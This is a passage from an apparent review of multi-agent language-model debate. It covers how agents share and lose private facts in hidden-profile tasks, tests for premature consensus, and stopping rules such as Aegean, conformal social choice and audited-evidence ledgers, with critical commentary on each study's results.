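| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 15 models tested. On average, the models scored 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% when a single agent had all the facts. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in a group. GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, for example, scored 75 points lower after discussion than it did alone with all the facts.

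Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks to find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents first share one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in round one | 92.6% | 98.2% |

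Agents could clearly use the facts once they had them. The size of the improvement is less certain. After ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark but 17.3% on the sampled tasks, and random sampling is unlikely to explain the drop. The instructions also limited each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged sharing, although a single private fact would have fitted.

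Smaller changes helped less. On the three tasks shared with human groups, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when told that agents had different information and 46.7% when told to share everything. Its score peaked at 15 rounds, but the drop at 20 is within the margin of error. Telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed speaking order with a controller that, after each message, challenges the leading answer, asks for clarification, requests new evidence or calls on an agent that has said little. Across 12 models, this improved accuracy on similar tasks. Accuracy sometimes exceeded that of agents that had all the evidence from the start, so their score is a useful comparison but not an upper limit.

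Agents do sometimes share and accept decisive facts without such help. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecast that depended on whether committed funds had passed $1.8 billion. One agent, whose private documents stressed heavy demand, put the probability at 0.86. The other two agents' documents gave the actual total, $1.39 billion. When they cited it, the first agent lowered its estimate to 0.11. This fact was more likely than most to be shared and accepted, because two agents had it and it was easy to interpret.

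### Following each fact through a debate

In HiddenBench, facts are lost mainly because agents never mention them. Wan and colleagues built DelibTrace to study facts that agents state at the start and later drop. It covers 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question.

GPT-5 first splits the background of a case into atomic facts, short statements that each express one piece of information. It merges overlapping facts and marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets or judges the issue. An average news story has about 16 facts, half of them critical. GPT-5 then sorts the facts into four partial, sometimes overlapping views of the case. Each agent receives one view and an assigned answer, yes or no, so that the group starts out divided.

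Each agent must include all its facts in its opening message. In each of three later rounds, it reads its own last message and those of the agents it is connected to, then writes one paragraph with its updated view. The instructions tell it to keep its facts and the details as far as possible. After each round, GPT-5 lists the facts in each message.

DelibTrace measures retention with the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets have in common divided by the number of different items in both:

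J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

For group retention, X contains all the facts the agents received, and Y contains those that still appear in at least one message. Agent retention uses the same calculation to compare each agent's own facts with those in its latest message, then averages the scores across agents. The second measure, stance entropy, is the entropy of the agents' yes-or-no answers. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when the agents are evenly split and 0 when they are unanimous.

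The table shows group retention of critical facts in the news debates when every agent read all the others' messages.

| | Opening messages | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

The models kept more in the moral dilemmas, where GPT-4.1 ended at 47% and the other two at 77–78%. Stance entropy in GPT-4.1's debates fell steadily over the same rounds, so its agents came to agree more while stating fewer of the facts.

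Repeated rewriting accounts for only part of the loss. In a self-reflection control, GPT-4.1's agents revised their messages on the news stories without seeing one another's, and they lost 19 percentage points of the critical facts over three rounds, compared with 68 in discussion. But agents in a discussion also have to fit replies to their peers into a single paragraph. A control that gave them unrelated text to read and answer would show how much of the extra loss comes from lack of space. GPT-4.1 may also simply write more briefly than the other models. When asked what a news article was about, it averaged 87 words, while Qwen averaged 133 and Gemini 146.

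### What the missing facts change

GPT-5 judged that the facts at least one agent still mentioned after round three would give a misleading picture in 65% of the moral dilemmas and 58% of the news stories. When it considered only the facts that every agent still mentioned, the share was about 90% or more, but it was already that high after round one. Agents that start with different facts have few in common at first, so measuring what discussion added requires the same figure for the opening messages.

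Wan and colleagues also tested 100 moral cases where people had largely agreed and a single model with the full background gave the same verdict. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of cases. They attribute these errors to lost facts, but the test can't show that this was the cause. Choosing only cases that the single model got right sets its error rate to zero, so almost any other procedure would look worse. If the agents also began with assigned answers, as in the main experiment, some had to defend the wrong verdict. A vote on the opening messages would have been a useful comparison.

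The final majority usually matched the answer the base model gave when asked directly. The match rate ranged from 59% to 76%, depending on the model, the type of case and the communication pattern, compared with about 50% for random yes-or-no answers. Wan and colleagues conclude that discussion pulls agents back to the model's prior tendency. But the model saw the background of the case before it answered, so the answers may also have matched because the facts supported them. Asking the model the question without the background would separate these explanations.

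They also report much lower stance entropy among AI agents than in real discussions on social media. The moral dilemmas can't establish that difference, because the team chose ones on which people's verdicts varied. Unlike the agents, the people had also not spent three rounds trying to persuade one another. The result is better evidence that AI groups reach agreement on questions that divide people than that discussion affects AI agents and people differently.

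### Which changes to the design helped

Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their answers much more varied but barely affected how many facts survived. A group can therefore keep disagreeing while losing the evidence behind its disagreement. An evaluator who measured only how varied the agents' positions were would miss this loss.

The communication pattern made little difference to group retention. In GPT-4.1's news debates, retention after three rounds was 32% when all agents read each other, 28% in a tree and 27% in a chain.

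Mixing models seemed to help more. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 60% of the critical facts in news stories, compared with 36% for groups made of three generations of GPT. Most of this benefit may come from including two models that drop fewer facts, since the three models averaged 56% when each had its own fully connected group.

### How far to trust the retention score

The agent-level score can fall when an agent learns a new fact. In a published discussion of whether someone would be wrong to stop reminding their boyfriend to renew his passport, one agent starts with six facts. Its last message contains two of them and one that it learned from a peer, so its retention is 2/7, or 29%. Without the new fact, its retention would have been 2/6, or 33%. An agent that kept all six facts and learned six more would score only 50%. Group retention does not have this problem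 and is the better measure of what survives.

Some of the loss is also harmless. The same agent said in its first message, but not in its last, that the passport had expired in May 2018. Nobody needs the month to judge whether the author owes him another reminder. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that summaries have to leave things out, and that their score doesn't yet separate useful compression from damage.

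The labels for critical facts are meant to make that distinction, but they are uncertain. Annotators saw two facts at a time and chose the critical one, so guessing would have matched GPT-5's label half the time, and they agreed with one another only moderately (0.54). The claim that the lost facts mattered depends on these labels, but the decline does not, since GPT-4.1 kept only 20% of all facts in the news debates.

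Whether an unrepeated fact is lost depends on what the agents can still read. DelibTrace's prompts contain only the latest messages, so a fact that every agent omits in one round is missing from the next prompt. HiddenBench gives agents the discussion so far, so a fact disclosed in round one remains available even if nobody repeats it. This may partly explain why full disclosure worked so well in HiddenBench, while GPT-4.1's groups in DelibTrace stated every fact at the start and still lost most of them. The retention score therefore overstates the loss in systems that keep the whole transcript, although an agent may still overlook a fact in a long one.

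Agents can reach a correct answer even when the group has lost some of the facts. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided reliable information among agents, then checked both their answer and how well they could reconstruct the full set of facts. In each of two settings, reconstruction was about 34% worse than for a system that had all the information, but accuracy was only 7% worse in one and 12% worse in the other. The first question often didn't require the missing facts, though a later question might.

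### An information-based test of premature consensus

These experiments suggest testing for premature consensus by checking whether the group agreed before its members had shared and discussed the decisive facts. This fits the definition of premature consensus more closely than measuring how quickly the group agreed.

The evaluator first records what each agent knows. To find the decisive facts, they give a fresh agent everything the group knows, remove one fact at a time, and note which removals change its answer. In the evacuation task, East Town looks reachable without the fact about the fire, so that fact is decisive. If two facts have the same effect, the evaluator needs to remove them together, because removing only one may not change the answer. They also need to run each test several times, because answers vary by chance.

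The evaluator then finds the round c in which the group agreed and, for each decisive fact d, the round a(d) in which an agent that favoured a conflicting answer first dealt with it. The agent may accept the fact or give a reason to discount it, but "I agree" is not enough. If nobody mentions the fact or nobody answers it, a(d) is infinite. The consensus is premature if

a(d) > c for at least one decisive fact.

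The table compares this test with one that treats any sudden early agreement as premature.

| Course of the evacuation debate | Test of speed | Test of information |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose East Town in round two, and nobody has mentioned the fire | Premature | Premature |
| Agents state every fact in round one, work through them in round two and choose North Hill | Premature | Not premature |
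| Agents repeat the shared facts for five rounds and gradually settle on East Town | Not premature | Premature |
| One agent mentions the fire in round two, nobody responds, and the group settles on East Town in round five | Not premature | Premature |

The balance score has the same weakness as the test of speed, since it rewards gradual agreement regardless of what the agents discussed. It would also penalise the forecasters for a sudden change, even though one accurate figure justified it.

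Babu and colleagues use a score that combines speed with information. Let p be the group's average probability for its leading answer, G a rating from 0 to 1 of how much relevant new evidence the latest message added, and K the number of options. The score is

P = p(1 − G) if p > 0.70, G < 0.30 and there have been fewer than K + 2 messages,

and zero otherwise. With three options, a group that is 80% confident after a second message with a rating of 0.1 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The controller needs only the discussion so far, so it can use the score while the debate is running. But G covers only the latest message. If the third message supplies the last decisive fact and the fourth merely accepts it, the score can flag a well-founded consensus. After the fifth message it is always zero, so it can't detect a group that slowly settles on East Town without ever hearing about the fire.

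Public agreement can also hide an objection. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes hidden-profile experiments in which each agent gives a private answer and a public statement in every round. An evaluator could collect both and date the consensus from the round in which the private answers agree.

The information-based test itself has not been tried, and it requires the agents' prompts and any documents they retrieved, as well as the transcript. The test can't detect a fact that no agent has, so a group may pass and still be wrong. When all the agents have the same information, as in an arithmetic problem, there are no private facts to find, and the evaluator can only check whether the agents answered one another's objections.

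On a contested question, a fact may be decisive for one stakeholder and irrelevant to another. A new estimate of flood damage in Miami might change the public agency's position on the building ban but not private industry's. The evaluator would then have to repeat the removal test for each stakeholder and count a fact as decisive if it changes any stakeholder's position.

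## Trials of rules for when a group may stop and what dissent it records

A designer who accepts conditional convergence still needs a rule for ending the debate. The information-based test of premature consensus is hard to apply during a debate because it requires knowing every agent's private facts and rerunning a model many times. Researchers have instead tried rules based on what a program can read as the debate runs, such as the agents' answers, their stated probabilities or a record of the evidence. Some of these rules also specify what the group reports if it has not agreed.

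### Stopping when judgments settle

Hu and colleagues, whose theorem favours debate over voting, had groups of seven agents judge other systems' answers for up to ten rounds. Their stopping rule applies to a whole batch of questions. After each round, a program counts how many of the seven agents are right on each question and fits a curve to the counts. The curve is a mixture of two distributions, so it can have one peak for questions that most agents get right and another for those that most get wrong. The program finds the largest gap between this round's cumulative curve and the previous round's, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If the curve puts the accuracy rate below one half for 40% of questions in round three and 37% in round four, the gap at that point is 0.03. The debate stops once the largest gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

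The rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds instead of the full ten, with an average of about five across 22 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy was never more than 1.03 percentage points lower than with all ten rounds. The rule therefore saved about half the computation, but a fixed limit of five rounds would have saved as much and may have been as accurate.

The rule detects when judgments stop changing, but those judgments may be poor. On the questions about sport, it ended Llama-3.1-8B's debates after seven rounds, when accuracy was about eight points below that of a vote on the opening answers. The curve can also stay the same while individual groups change, for instance if twenty groups move from right to wrong and twenty others move from wrong to right.

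As Hu and colleagues describe it, the rule also needs an answer key to count the right judgments. A designer without a key for the questions being debated could run the rule on sample questions with known answers and adopt the resulting number of rounds, but every later debate would then have the same fixed limit.

### Agreement that lasts

A group can also stop too early, on an agreement that would not have lasted another round. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then 13, 17 and 13 after reading one another's reasoning. The correct answer is 13, but a majority vote in the first round would have returned 17.

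Their rule, Aegean, borrows from the protocols that keep copies of a database consistent. One agent acts as leader and collects answers from a majority of the group without waiting for the rest. The leader sends these answers and the reasoning behind them to every agent, collects a majority of the revised answers, and repeats. It returns an answer only when enough agents have supported it for enough consecutive rounds (by default, two of three agents for two rounds), then cancels unfinished work. In the example, 17 leads in round one and 13 in round two, so the count of consecutive rounds starts again, and the leader returns 13 after round three.

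On school mathematics, accuracy was 85% when agreement had to last one round and about 98% when it had to last two. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy further. A second round tests whether agreement lasts, but it also gives the agents another chance to correct themselves, so the gain may not come from the persistence requirement alone. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving every group the same extra round and then taking a vote.

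The main trial measured how much time and how many tokens Aegean saved compared with a baseline in which the group waited for every agent in each round, continued to a fixed limit and then voted. With three commercial models, Aegean cut the average time per problem from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on school mathematics and from 544 to 199 seconds on olympiad problems. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the baseline on all four benchmarks. Aegean saved much of this time by not waiting for slow agents, since the slowest model in a round could take 11 to 64 times as long as the fastest. The baseline agents wrote 4.4 times as many tokens on school mathematics but only 1.1 times as many on olympiad problems, where Aegean's agents took longer to agree.

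Ruan and colleagues also prove that the quality of Aegean's successive outputs never falls, assuming that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test doesn't support this assumption. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of a set of competition problems. After reading its solutions, Llama-3.1-8B solved 54.4%, far more than the 3% it solved alone but below the minimum of 70% that the assumption requires.

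Requiring an answer to persist across rounds can't detect copying either. In the first group of the 20-40-50 example, all three agents answer 20 in round two. If they repeat it in round three, Aegean returns 20, which is wrong.

### Acting only when one answer is left

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, propose a rule that can decline to act on a unanimous answer. They call it conformal social choice, after conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. It has four steps:

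1. The agents debate, and each states a probability for every option.
2. A program averages these into one pooled probability per option.
3. On questions with known answers, the program checks how much pooled probability the right answer received, and sets a cut-off that would have kept the right answer nearly every time.
4. On a new question, every option at or above the cut-off enters the set. If the set has one option, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and if it is empty, a person reviews the whole case.

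The following numbers are invented. A designer has 19 questions with known answers and tolerates a miss rate, α, of 0.10. Each question gets a score of 1 minus the pooled probability of its right answer, so a high score means that the group thought the truth unlikely. The program ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

⌈(19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10)⌉ = 18.

Suppose this score is 0.70, so the cut-off is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Three agents now work on a new question whose right answer is 40.

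| | 20 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Agent 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pooled | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

All three agents favour 20, which is wrong, so a consensus rule would return it. The conformal set contains both 20 and 40, so the question goes to a person. But if the agents had persuaded one another to give 20 a probability of 0.90, the set would contain only 20 and the system would act on the wrong answer.

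The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α in a round chosen in advance. This holds because a new question from the same source as the other 19 is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Its score therefore has at least an 18/20 chance of being no higher than the eighteenth-lowest of the original 19. The agents' probabilities need not be accurate, though poor ones produce larger sets.

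This guarantee covers how often the sets contain the right answer, averaged over many questions, but not how often the system is right when it acts. Suppose that 90 of 100 sets contain the right answer and that 60 of the 100 have a single option. If all ten misses were among those 60, the system would be right only 83% of the time when it acted. The guarantee also no longer holds if the new questions differ in kind from the old ones, or if the designer stops each debate in the first round that leaves one option, because the round then depends on the result. Wang and colleagues state this last limit and report their results for such stopping only as observations.

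In the trial, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated MMLU-Pro questions in eight subjects for four rounds. The agents disagreed at first on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and they ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer to 469 of these. Including the questions on which they agreed from the start, the agents gave 586 unanimous wrong answers and 3,434 unanimous right ones in the last round. The table compares three ways of handling these unanimous answers, with α set to 0.05. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

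| Rule | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every consensus | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% | 96% |
| Accept if the top pooled probability is at least 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% | 95% |

The conformal rule caught most of the false agreements, but the agents reasoned no better than before. Wang and colleagues stress that accuracy rose because the system answered fewer questions. A plain threshold did nearly as well and sent fewer right answers for review. The conformal method also provides the guarantee and a list of candidate answers for the reviewer. On law questions, that list averaged 6.9 of the ten options, which would save a reviewer little work.

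The benefit also varied by subject. In law, when the system could stop in the first round with a single option, its accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 67.9% for stopping at consensus, but it settled only 6.2% of the questions. In mathematics, accuracy did not improve, and the final sets flagged only 11.4% of the unanimous errors. The groups were already right about 95% of the time in mathematics, so single answers could meet the target without catching the mistakes.

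Each full debate took 12 model calls. The sets from the opening answers took only three and also came close to the target, so comparing them with the sets after debate shows what the other nine calls added. In chemistry, debate cut the average set from 2.57 options to 1.81. In law it made almost no difference, and in health the sets grew from 3.73 options to 4.13. The reduction in chemistry might have come from the agents reconsidering the question rather than from reading their peers' answers. Debate with a majority vote was more accurate than self-reflection in this trial, but that comparison did not measure set size.

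### Keeping dissent in the result

Conformal social choice needs questions with known answers, so it can't decide when agents have talked enough about a building ban in Miami. On such questions a group may have to report a decision together with the disagreement that remains. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, designed a procedure that always ends in such a report. Four agents have different roles: one defines the problem, one looks for new options, one tests them and one combines ideas. Each contribution carries one of 14 labels, such as "propose", "challenge", "ground" (tie a point to evidence) or "update" (revise one's own position). A session runs as follows:

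1. Each agent privately submits its view of the problem, its proposals and its concerns.
2. A program merges duplicates into a short list of options.
3. The agents support, challenge and revise the options, then drop the weaker ones.
4. They score the finalists against explicit criteria.
5. The session ends if one option leads by a set margin, has enough support, or faces no objection serious enough to block it. Otherwise the agents return to step 3 until they run out of rounds.
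6. If they run out, a fixed series of tie-breaking rules picks a winner, starting with the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons.

The final report lists the chosen option, the unresolved objections, the dissenters' position and reasons, and the conditions for reopening the decision. For Miami, it might recommend a ban in the lowest-lying zone, record private industry's objection that the flood estimates are out of date, and list a new survey as grounds to reopen. Later readers can then see the losing side's argument and whether the group ever answered it.

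Prakash tested the procedure on 45 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A newer Gemini model scored the results from 1 to 10, with the name of the system that produced each one hidden.

| | All tasks | Hidden-profile tasks | Routine tasks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured deliberation | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |
| Vote by four agents | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
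| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, structured deliberation beat unstructured debate by 0.95 points, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 1.54. But it used about 25 times as many tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of structure from that of extra computation. A single agent did better overall with 1/62 of the tokens. The structured groups beat the single agent only on the five hidden-profile tasks, by 0.31 points.

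It is also unclear which part of the procedure helped. Versions without the roles, the labels or the convergence procedure scored 8.61, 8.32 and 8.33 respectively. All three scores were slightly above the full version's, but the comparison covered only 25 tasks. The tie-breaking rules for persistent disagreement were at least used often, because about half the sessions failed the convergence test.

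A minority report appeared in 98% of the structured sessions and in none of the others, largely because only the structured procedure requires one. The single agent listed more objections per task (7.3 against 3.8) and more risks (10.5 against 4.3), but a single agent can't supply a record of who held which view. Prakash checked whether a minority report was present, but not whether the dissenting agents would have accepted it as a fair account. An experimenter could test this by showing each dissenter the report and asking what is missing.

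### Letting audited evidence decide

*TRACE* gives agreement no weight in the verdict. The agents debate to bring out evidence and objections. An audit checks each item's source and whether the item supports the claim, and the items that pass go into a ledger. A judge outside the group, such as a formal checker or a model that took no part in the debate, then reaches the verdict from the ledger.

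The debate may end for any of four reasons: the claim has enough audited support and no serious objection outstanding, the claim fails one of the checks, further exchange has stopped producing anything new, or the group needs evidence it can't obtain. In the last case, the verdict is to defer and to name the evidence that would most reduce the uncertainty. For example, an official would learn more from "defer until the city has surveyed its sea walls" than from "no consensus".

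The first two endings resemble a classical statistical test, in which evidence accumulates until the odds cross a threshold. If the designer tolerates a 5% chance of each kind of error, the thresholds are odds of 19 to 1 for the claim and 19 to 1 against. This test takes the fewest turns on average to reach a verdict if each turn supplies independent evidence, but agents that have read one another's messages generally don't supply independent evidence.

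*TRACE* also defines a measure of how much of a group's movement came with evidence, the warranted convergence ratio:

WCR = (change in belief during turns that added audited evidence) / (total change in belief)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's belief that the ban would work rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when an agent produces a flood map, then to 0.8 and 0.9 over two turns with nothing new. The ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so half the movement occurred without new evidence. This score is closer to the wording of conditional convergence than any score based on stances alone, but it has gaps. If an agent gives in to peer pressure in the same turn that an irrelevant document arrives, the change looks warranted. And an agent that corrects its arithmetic after a peer points out the error has learned no new fact, so the score depends on whether the ledger counts reasoning as evidence.

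Two further checks require only rerunning the debate. The first changes the order in which the agents speak. If the verdict changes too, the order helped to produce it. The second removes the evidence said to support the verdict, which did not determine the outcome if the agents still reach the same verdict without it.

*TRACE* proposes all of this but leaves the experiments to future work. Its worked cases are illustrations, including a flood rescue in which a drone's observation overturns a confident route forecast. Language models would do most of the auditing, and they have known weaknesses as judges. *TRACE* responds that a typed record lets others check each step, and that designers must measure how reliable those checks are.

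### What the trials show about the criteria

Stability is useful for saving computation but nearly useless as a sign of truth. A group that settles on a wrong answer can still earn a perfect stability score, and it passes the tests used by Hu and colleagues and by Ruan and colleagues. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, 14% of all questions ended in unanimous error after four rounds, and a rule that trusted settled agreement would have accepted nearly all of them.

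The same trial gives some practical support to pluralism. When agents all named the same wrong answer, they often still gave other answers enough probability to reveal doubt, which a vote would have discarded. Telling agents not to conform blocked helpful changes of mind along with harmful ones, and flagging doubtful agreement avoids this problem. However, people then have to handle the flagged cases.

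None of the trials tested conditional convergence, which concerns whether reasoned exchange produced the agreement. The conformal rule would pass a group that reached the right answer by imitation and flag one that argued its way to a correct but hesitant answer. This may not matter to someone who only needs accurate answers, but it does matter to stakeholders who want to know whether anyone dealt with their objection.

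The trials also took place outside deployed systems. Wang and colleagues work at Amazon Web Services and the bank HSBC, but they used public benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues simulated the traffic of a live service with benchmark problems, Prakash used written test tasks, and Pitre and colleagues tested their debate scores on research debates. These results don't show whether any company uses such rules or scores in its products. A trial in real use would also have to measure the reviewers' time and mistakes. The accuracy figures for conformal social choice exclude both because they cover only the questions the system answered itself.
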